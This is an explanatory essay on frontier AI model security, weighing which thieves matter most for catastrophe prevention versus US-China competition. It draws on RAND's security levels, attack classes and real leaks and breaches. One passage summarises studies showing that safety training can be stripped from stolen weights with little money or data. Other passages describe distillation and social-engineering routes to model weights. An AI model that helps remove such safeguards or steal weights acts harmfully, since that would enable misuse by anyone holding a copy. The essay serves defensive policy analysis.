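# Which attackers frontier AI security should put first, for safety and for national competition

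## Assets, attackers and security levels

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the know-how behind them, from theft. Training one such model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. The trained model is a computer file that thieves can copy. The thief might be a hobbyist, a ransomware gang, an employee with a grievance or a foreign intelligence service.

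Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cannot defend equally well against every attacker. Measures that stop an intelligence service cost far more, and inconvenience researchers far more, than measures that stop a hobbyist. Someone therefore has to rank the attackers, and the ranking depends on what security is for. The safety goal is to prevent a catastrophe from a dangerous model, whoever obtains it, while the competition goal is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. People with different goals can still share a description of the assets, attackers and defences. The usual one comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published by RAND, an American research organisation.

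### Weights, insights and outputs

A language model consists of its architecture, which is a fixed structure, and its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. The weights hold what the model has learned, and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. According to RAND, someone who copies them needs only two other things to use the model, the architecture, which a skilled person may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run it on. In 2024, running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Prices have changed since then, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

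Stealing the weights also lets a thief avoid the developer's safeguards. Some of these run on the company's servers, such as filters that screen requests, monitoring that identifies suspicious customers, and the ability to close an account or shut down the service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers lose all of these controls once outsiders can download the weights, because a copy runs on machines the developer cannot see. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, since developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy still refuses those requests at first, but the thief can remove the refusals with further training.

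*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments showing that a model's safety training can be removed with little money or data. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing power. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals. Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from a closed model through its owner's customisation service, though the owner could withdraw that service afterwards. Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have begun to test newer ones for resistance to tampering, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Still, anyone planning a defence should assume that a thief could soon remove a stolen model's refusals.

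Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the report on weights, lists architectures such as the transformer, which underlies today's language models, as well as recipes for cleaning training data, methods of refining a model after its main training, and ways to make a finished model run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year.

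Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but that model becomes outdated, whereas a stolen insight can be applied to every model the thief trains afterwards. To use the insight, the thief must already have chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. An adversary who obtained the method before it was published could have made all its later language models far more usable, but without the means to train models it could have done little except sell the method on.

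Weights and insights also leak in different ways. Weights take up terabytes and have to leave through a network or on a disk, both of which a company can watch. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and it can be found in code, documents, chat channels and people's heads. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the second report said that some of the most important insights could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND therefore gives insights a separate scale, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5, and a company might reasonably aim for level 4 with its weights and level 2 with its insights. However, somebody who holds the weights can work out some of the techniques that went into them.

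Outputs are the answers a model returns to any paying customer through a website or a programming interface. Customers have no access to the weights, and the company can filter, log and ration every answer. But a rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 American agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation gives the rival an imitation of the original model, and the rival has to supply its own chips and training run.

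### Five classes of attack

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 framework. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. Six came from government, six from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also used published evidence and ran workshops where the experts could debate each other's estimates. They wanted companies and policymakers to mean the same thing when they call a model secure.

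The framework sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", by the resources and skill behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
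| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

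These are classes of operation, and one organisation can run operations in several of them. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A state that could run an OC5 operation against an AI company may prefer to use it on another target, so the threat it poses to the company depends as much on its priorities as on its skill.

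OC4's budget of $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, is $100,000 each, which would hardly cover their pay. OC4 ranks above OC3 because the state already has hacking infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks before the operation begins. Attacking one more target costs such attackers little extra, and RAND warns against judging how safe a system is by what it would cost to break into it from scratch.

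RAND's OC3 class combines ten outsiders who have a million dollars and no access with a single employee who has extensive access and few other resources. RAND groups them because a company must invest about as much to defend against one as the other, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. This makes sense for budgeting but less sense for a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what harm would follow. A company could shut out every ransomware gang and still lose its weights to a researcher with a grudge, even though both attackers belong to OC3. Anyone who fears one more than the other has to assess them separately.

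### Routes to the weights and their odds

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues list 38. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. The fifth is attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are attacks through suppliers, physical intrusion, special technical access such as wiretaps, and human intelligence, which covers bribery,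 extortion and getting an agent hired. An attacker needs only one open route, so strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

The experts then estimated, for every vector, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Three rows of the table, converted into percentages, show how differently the odds can rise from one class to the next. A zero-day, in the second row, is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

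| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

Nearly any attacker can use social engineering, so training staff against it helps a company whichever attacker it fears. Getting an agent hired is mainly a method for states. Zero-day exploits fall in between, within reach of professional teams but not opportunists.

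Across the whole table, OC1 has no vectors with a better than 60 per cent chance of success, OC2 has 2, OC3 has 13, OC4 has 18 and OC5 has 29. The step from opportunists to syndicates and insiders adds 11 such vectors, as many as the step from a state's standard operations to its top priorities. This measure is crude, since it gives a bribe the same weight as an armed break-in, but it is evidence against the idea that only states are dangerous. Nine vectors (eight, according to RAND's text) score the minimum for every class up to OC3 and more than that for OC4 or OC5. They include hidden backdoors in security products and reading secrets from a machine's stray emissions. A company that has ruled out state attackers can largely ignore these nine.

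The percentages should not be read as the chance of losing a model, partly because two assumptions raise them. The experts imagined the victim as an average technology company with only the most basic protection, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. However, each figure covers only one attempt. If a single OC2 operation with a zero-day has a 30 per cent chance of success, and ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Real attempts on the same system are hardly independent, because a defence that stops one will tend to stop the next, but the more common a type of attacker is, the more likely it is that one succeeds.

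The estimates are also from 2024. RAND's researchers marked the vectors they expected to change quickly, and the single zero-day was not one of them. Thiergart (2025) recounted in *Security*, a conference talk, that by May 2025 somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from after April 2026, reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but the low zero-day scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably out of date, and the gap between amateurs and professionals is probably smaller than the estimates suggest.

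### Five security levels

RAND defines its security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, SL2 can probably stop most OC2 attackers, and so on up to SL5. For each level, RAND adds a benchmark, a list of measures that the experts thought would be roughly enough to reach it.

At SL1 a company follows ordinary good practice, such as two-factor authentication and access logs. It is better off buying standard security products than building its own, which are more likely to add holes than to close them. At SL2 the company applies the same kinds of measures thoroughly. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and outsiders regularly test its defences. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

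SL3 adds defences against insiders. The company cuts the number of people with access to the weights, runs a programme to detect disloyal or compromised staff, and lets even authorised users reach the model only through software that makes copying hard. The benchmark also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 moves crucial protections from software into hardware, for example with confidential computing, which shields the weights while the machine is using them. At SL5 the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it needs them to serve customers. RAND describes SL5 more tentatively than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it judged SL5 not yet achievable.

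The experts largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only about details of SL3. They were more divided about the upper levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, spending beyond SL3 is mostly waste, and if the second is right, so is spending on SL5. The framework can't settle this disagreement, so a company that announces SL4 or SL5 is relying on a contested list, whereas "SL3" has a fairly definite meaning.

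### What is publicly known

Companies do not publish their security level, so the available figures are outside estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, thought that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4 and others much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at broadly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in the network, and SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware. The two estimates suggest slow progress, but neither rests on an audit. If both are about right, a frontier company can expect to repel criminals but has no good reason to expect to repel a determined state.

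Even that may overstate their security. The same essay lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, none of which required the resources of a state. In March, a faulty setting in the company's publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, according to press reports, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access. They could run the model, but the essay does not report that they copied it.

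The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, and none seems to have surfaced in the year since. But RAND said in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recalled. One was a language model from Meta, in 2023, and the other was from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if theft means a break-in, though the distinction makes little difference to somebody worried about who can run a model.

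The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier models is better evidence against public leaks than against state espionage. A public leak would be unlikely to go unnoticed for long, because anyone could download the weights. A state that had copied a model would have every reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. The public record would therefore look roughly the same whether or not states had stolen frontier models.

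## How the goal changes which theft matters most

A secret theft by the Chinese state is the worst kind for people who want the United States to stay ahead of China, while people who want to prevent a catastrophe may worry more about a theft that the whole world hears about on the same day. Advocates of the two goals also disagree about which asset to guard first and how long a stolen model remains harmful.

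### Stopping China from catching up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the competition goal in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far better than any person, to follow and to decide military competition between states. He argued that the trillions of dollars America was going to invest would be wasted if China could copy the result.

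Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as AI was beginning to speed up its own development. He thought China could put copies of it to work immediately, even if its own companies had been far behind, and any American lead would vanish. In his view, stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe behind it.

In 2024 he considered it more urgent to protect algorithmic insights than weights, because companies were already inventing the techniques that AGI would need. Algorithms were improving threefold a year, so several years of secrets could help as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. On those figures, one year of leaked insights would cancel the effect of the controls.

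Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in the summer of 2026, and public evidence does not show whether he was right. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says China is close to the frontier because of export control evasion and distillation, neither of which requires a spy inside the company. Anthropic's account is weak evidence against his prediction, since a company may not know what spies have taken.

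Arnold (2025), a political scientist, raises the same concern in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks. Arnold fears that China will reach advanced AGI first, through its own efforts, espionage or sabotage. Sabotage widens the threat model, because an attacker can set back an American company without copying anything. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre.

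Arnold compares AI companies to private nuclear facilities and concludes that rules requiring them to disclose their safety practices cannot protect them from spies. Arnold proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, and developers of intermediate ones would have to keep their weights and new algorithms secret. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff and treat both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. A model's tier depends on what it can do, such as planning strategically or helping with weapons, so even a plan aimed at China first sorts models by how dangerous they are.

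### Preventing harm from any copy

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the researcher who led RAND's report on model weights. Asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the developer releases a better one, Nevo said that depends on what the defender is worried about. If the worry is which country has the most capable models, the stolen model's age matters, though the theft might still give the thief years of advantage. Nevo's main concern was the safety risk that somebody would use a model "to do something terrible", which releasing a newer model does not prevent.

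Nevo had in mind terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchist hackers, among others. Less than a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, somebody built ChaosGPT, a program that used the model to try to destroy humanity. It failed, but it showed that at least one person would try. Nevo worried most about biological weapons, while admitting to a possible bias from also working on biosecurity.

The claim that a stolen model stays dangerous is stronger for biology than for hacking. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to a thief once defenders, perhaps using a newer model, have fixed the flaws it can find. There is no similarly quick fix for biological threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, remarks in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

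Dan Lahav, another author of the RAND report, made a broader point in *The AI Security Landscape*, a joint talk with Nevo: "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Even if researchers make a model behave well, a thief could undo their work. The talk covered states as well as terrorists. Lahav said that China employs more than 100,000 state hackers, and Nevo described SL5 as the level a company would need to be secure against China.

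A second danger within the safety goal is that people lose control of an AI system. Jeffrey Ladish pointed out in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most plans for handling a model nobody fully trusts require its developer to be very cautious. Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, doubted that anyone desperate enough to steal such a model would be so careful. A thief might race ahead by making it larger or training it further in dangerous ways.

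Misuse is a reason to fear a large number of small groups, since any one of them might want to kill many people. Loss of control through further development is a danger only from the few thieves with enough chips and engineers to develop a stolen model, and those are mostly states. Someone whose goal is safety could therefore rank China at the bottom or near the top, depending on which catastrophe seems more likely.

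### Deterring states and shutting out everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats rival states and rogue actors as separate problems. It proposes deterring rival states. If one superpower tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first by covert hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Each superpower knows this, so none dares to try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

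Terrorists are less predictable than states, and the threat of sabotage may not deter them, so states have to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore design information security to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, but not the most capable states. They think publicly releasing weights that help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

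They also object to the measures needed to keep China out. At most American AI companies, they write, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send talent abroad, and the company might have to move the remaining researchers to an isolated site. Against this sort of objection, Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that America would do better to go at 90 per cent of full speed and keep what it develops than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its American rivals, so he wanted all of them to accept the same measures.

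The two sides disagree mainly about whether a large lead is worth having. Aschenbrenner thinks the safety of the free world depends on having one. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers will not tolerate a large disadvantage in AI, so a serious attempt to gain a large lead will provoke an attack. They also consider some espionage stabilising, because a state that can see its rival's projects is less likely to act on a rumour. On their view, shutting out every Chinese spy would make conflict more likely.

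Deterrence can discourage a state from using AI to seize dominance, but it does not prevent the state from copying a model. If China secretly ran a stolen model, the United States would have to find out before it could threaten a response. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spying and inspections to detect this, and they accept that more than one superpower will have capable AI. Their division of labour is inadequate for anyone who does not accept that, however well it works against terrorists.

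### Four questions about a stolen copy

Four questions show how the goals differ: who ends up with the stolen copy, whether they can run it at scale, whether they will publish it or keep it secret, and whether the victim would know.

Under the competition goal, the nationality of whoever holds a stolen model matters most. A fraud ring in Europe that holds an American model does not bring China any closer to the frontier. Under the safety goal, the danger depends on whether the holders want to do great harm, how careful they are, and how many of them there are.

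Scale matters far more to a state than to a terrorist. Running one copy of a model is cheap, and may be enough for somebody who wants help with a pathogen. National power comes from running an enormous number of copies. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on. Running that many copies takes huge data centres, so a shortage of chips limits what a state can gain from a theft. It would also limit how quickly a thief could use a stolen model to develop a more dangerous one.

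Once a thief publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Publication gives many more people the chance to misuse them, so it is nearly always worse for safety than the thief keeping them private. For national competition, private use can be worse, because a rival state that keeps its copy to itself gains an advantage that other countries don't share.

A victim that knows about a theft can limit the harm, even though it can't get the copy back. A company can look for the software flaws its model would find and get them repaired, and it can warn the firms that make DNA to order. A government can stop planning around a lead that no longer exists. None of this can happen until the theft is discovered, which may take a long time. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence used a software update to put hidden entrances into 18,000 organisations.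 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed.

### One model in three hands

Imagine a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, find serious software flaws and do useful AI research. Its developer expects to have a better one in nine months. The table gives the likely answers to the four questions for three thieves.

| | Criminal group | Anonymous leaker | Chinese state |
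|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up with the copy? | The group and its customers | Anyone, including China | State agencies and the companies they choose |
| Can they run it at scale? | Only modestly, on rented or hijacked machines | Some downloaders can, most cannot | Yes, as far as the supply of chips allows |
| Will they publish it? | Probably not while it earns money, though they may threaten to | Yes, at once | No |
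| Would the victim know? | Yes if they demand a ransom, otherwise perhaps not | Yes, within hours or days | Perhaps never |

Criminals want money, so they would use a stolen model to break into companies and write convincing scams, but they would have no financial reason to cause a pandemic. The greater danger to safety is that they sell the copy to someone with other aims, or guard it so badly that a third party steals it. For national competition, the theft would help China only if China bought the copy, though a state might well prefer paying a gang to running an expensive operation of its own.

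The leaker may mean no harm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about employees who believe that everyone should have access to the technology. When Mistral's Miqu model leaked in 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Once a model as dangerous as this one is online, the leaker's motives no longer matter, because every terrorist group with access to suitable machines can try to use it, then and for years afterwards. The leak also hurts national competition, since China can download the file, but some of that loss fades after nine months, when the developer has a better model.

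China's government is less likely than a terrorist group to release a pathogen, or to help anyone else do so, because a pandemic could kill many of its own people and it has to fear retaliation. It might use a stolen model for hacking, and it could use many copies of it for AI research. Its engineers would gain months of progress, and American officials might still believe the United States was ahead.

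If the goal is national competition, a single theft by the Chinese state does the most damage, followed by one by the leaker and then one by the criminals. Someone who fears misuse would put the leaker first, the criminals second and the state last. Someone who fears loss of control might put the state first, or at least level with the leaker. These rankings compare the harm from one successful theft. How much to spend on defending against each attacker also depends on how likely each theft is, which requires numerical estimates.

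If attackers steal an algorithmic insight instead of the weights, they differ little in how much they threaten safety. Gangs and terrorists lack the means to train a model with it. Publishing the insight would help AI developers everywhere, including in China, but would not immediately give anyone a dangerous model. Protecting insights therefore deserves a much larger share of a security budget when the goal is competition than when it is safety.

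### Should hawks fear leakers?

Hawks, who put the competition goal first, cannot ignore leakers, because China can download a leaked model as easily as anyone else, without hacking, bribing anyone or risking a diplomatic crisis. A company could keep out all of Chinese intelligence and still lose its lead because one employee posted the model on a file-sharing site. *Situational Awareness* makes the related point that weak security in general also lets Russia, Iran and North Korea get the technology.

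A hawk can reply that a leak is a single, public event. After one, the Americans know what China has, can adjust their plans, and will probably have a better model before long. Spies who remain inside a company may take that better model too, along with the code and insights behind it, without the company suspecting it. A hawk with money for only one defence might reasonably spend it on finding the spies.

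This reply works for an ordinary model, which loses value as newer ones arrive, but not for the model Aschenbrenner fears most. If a single copy of an automated AI researcher is enough for China to start its own rapid progress, it hardly matters whether a spy or a volunteer supplied it, and China might overtake the developer before the developer's next model is ready. Hawks who believe such a model is close should therefore worry about leakers nearly as much as safety advocates do. Hawks who expect slow progress have a better excuse for concentrating on espionage.

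### Should safety advocates fear spies?

The opposite argument is that theft by China would take away the time that safety work needs. A developer that is ahead has time to stop and test a model, or to delay a release while it fixes a problem. If China steals the model, the lead disappears and every delay puts the developer behind. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. Both sides would then race through the most dangerous period, and he expects China to skip precautions that an American project would take.

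In the LessWrong post *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (6 December 2026), Harjas draws a more radical conclusion from the same premise. American companies justify their haste by saying that the country has to stay ahead of China. But if China can steal whatever they build, haste does not keep America ahead, and the theft of an automated researcher would erase the lead just when it was most needed for safety work. Harjas concludes that the companies should not advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. As evidence of their weakness, the post describes how Hacktron, a security start-up, took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. That is a serious lapse, although taking over two accounts falls far short of copying the weights.

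Sources disagree about how much time safety work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it well. Anthropic hopes tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. That lead would be about as long as the delay, so a theft that cut it to two months would leave too little time for the plan to work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by contrast, treats the effect of safety concerns on the race as too small to matter. If caution slows developers that little, safety does not need a long lead, and losing one to a spy does less harm.

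But the best reply is that a lead helps safety only if somebody uses it for safety. American companies compete with one another as well as with China. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but a company that waits alone also gives OpenAI and Google time to catch up. Amodei's plan therefore requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Until they coordinate, American companies may use up much of any national lead competing with one another. And if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a large lead invites sabotage, such a lead may shorten the time available for safety.

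The argument from the lead also assumes that China would be the more reckless of the two, and recent evidence on this is mixed. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), President Trump said on 20 November that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Four days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. But the journal did not call for a slowdown, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The warning and the vague agreement are not good reasons to assume that China would handle a stolen model carefully.

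Safety advocates therefore have a strong reason to fear Chinese spies if the model can automate AI research, China has the chips to run it at scale, and American developers would have used their lead to be careful. If any of these conditions is not met, a public leak of a model that can help make biological weapons remains the worse theft for safety.

### People who hold both goals

Most of the writers discussed here have more than one goal. Aschenbrenner warns that terrorists could steal a model and ignore its safeguards, and Nevo tells policymakers what it would take to keep out China. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy meant both to secure the United States' geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly commentary on AI and its risks, worries in *AI #197* (2026) about what new AI capabilities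 would mean if closed American models did not have a large lead.

Amodei's 2026 essays are the fullest example of one person holding both goals. According to a published abstract, the major risks of powerful AI set out in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, include AI systems with their own aims, small groups with biological or cyber weapons, and large actors who use AI to impose totalitarian rule. The last two call for defences against different attackers. Banning chip sales to China does little to stop a lone terrorist who has already downloaded a model, nor does a filter on a company's website offer much protection against a foreign army that has its own.

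*Policy on the AI Exponential* discusses safety and national competition in separate sections. In the section on public safety, Amodei wants independent testers to check models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In the section on geopolitics, he proposes that democracies share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, and he warns that a nation three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September, he wants to slow AI progress without giving up the American lead.

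Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in pursuing both safety and national competition. If AI may soon escape human control, Americans shouldn't assume that they would still control it after winning. This shows that a lead is not enough for safety, but it doesn't show that the two goals are incompatible. A person can consistently want AI to develop slowly and want democracies to stay ahead while it does. Bauschard also raises a fair challenge to the competition goal by doubting that a better model would bring military domination, which depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else.

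Someone who cares about both safety and national competition still has to choose when the two goals compete for the same money or engineers. Amodei cares about both, but that does not settle whether Anthropic should next spend on catching a disloyal employee or on hardware that resists Chinese intelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asks companies to protect their weights and to work with the government against "major threat actors", but he does not say which actors should come first.

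## Criminals, amateurs and public leaks

Safety advocates worry more than hawks do about criminals, lone hackers and people who post models online. Five incidents since 2023 show what people with no known state backing have done. In two, a complete model reached the public internet. In the other three, outsiders got into OpenAI's systems, but there is no public report that they copied a model.

### Two leaked models

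In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA was then the most powerful language model that anyone could download. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was in the worst position of all, because every malicious actor could get the model while most of the public still lacked proper access.

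Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), they complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note from a fake son asking a parent for money. But the misuse they could cite was minor. People had used LLaMA to automate chats on a dating app, and Stanford researchers had taken down a chatbot built on it because it gave false and troubling answers. This mild aftermath is poor evidence about future leaks, because LLaMA could not have helped anyone much with a biological weapon.

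The Mistral leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the French company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. The model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mensch did not demand its removal but only suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. The watermark could help Mistral identify whose copy had leaked, but it could not undo the leak. Compression made the leak worse by letting the model run on weaker computers.

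Meta had sent its weights to outside researchers, and Mistral had given a copy to a customer, whose employee posted it. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the developer, so better defences around the companies' own servers would have made no difference. The number of outsiders who held a copy mattered more, and the senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. A developer's own staff can also leak a model deliberately, and stopping them takes other measures.

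### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the hacker is not thought to have obtained training data or algorithms. The hacker probably took discussions of techniques but not the code that implements them.

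The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

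If the goal is national competition, this reasoning holds only if the executives were right about the hacker and the hacker kept the material private, and both are doubtful. "No known ties" may mean only that nobody has found any, and a lawyer quoted by ITPro thinks state-backed crime groups and mercenaries are targeting AI companies aggressively. The executives gave up a good way to check their judgement by not calling the FBI, which might have recognised the intruder from other cases. Even a hacker who acted alone could have sold the material to China, since selling is almost the only way an individual can profit from algorithmic insights.

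If one person could break in and read the forum, Chinese intelligence presumably could too, and might already have done so. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

The fact that the hacker was a private individual is not reassuring for safety, because dangerous individuals are a large part of what safety advocates fear. The theft was minor because the hacker took conversations about model design, not a model that someone could run. If the same person had copied the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen, executives applying the same test would still have classed the theft as no threat to national security. A company would do better to decide whom to tell based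 on what the intruder took and how easily others could break in the same way, both of which are usually easier to establish than the intruder's identity.

### Two ways into OpenAI in 2026

In spring 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP distributed 84 malicious software packages linked to TanStack, a set of free tools that many programmers use, as Paganini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' computers. From there it reached some of the company's internal code repositories and copied a limited number of credentials, such as passwords and keys.

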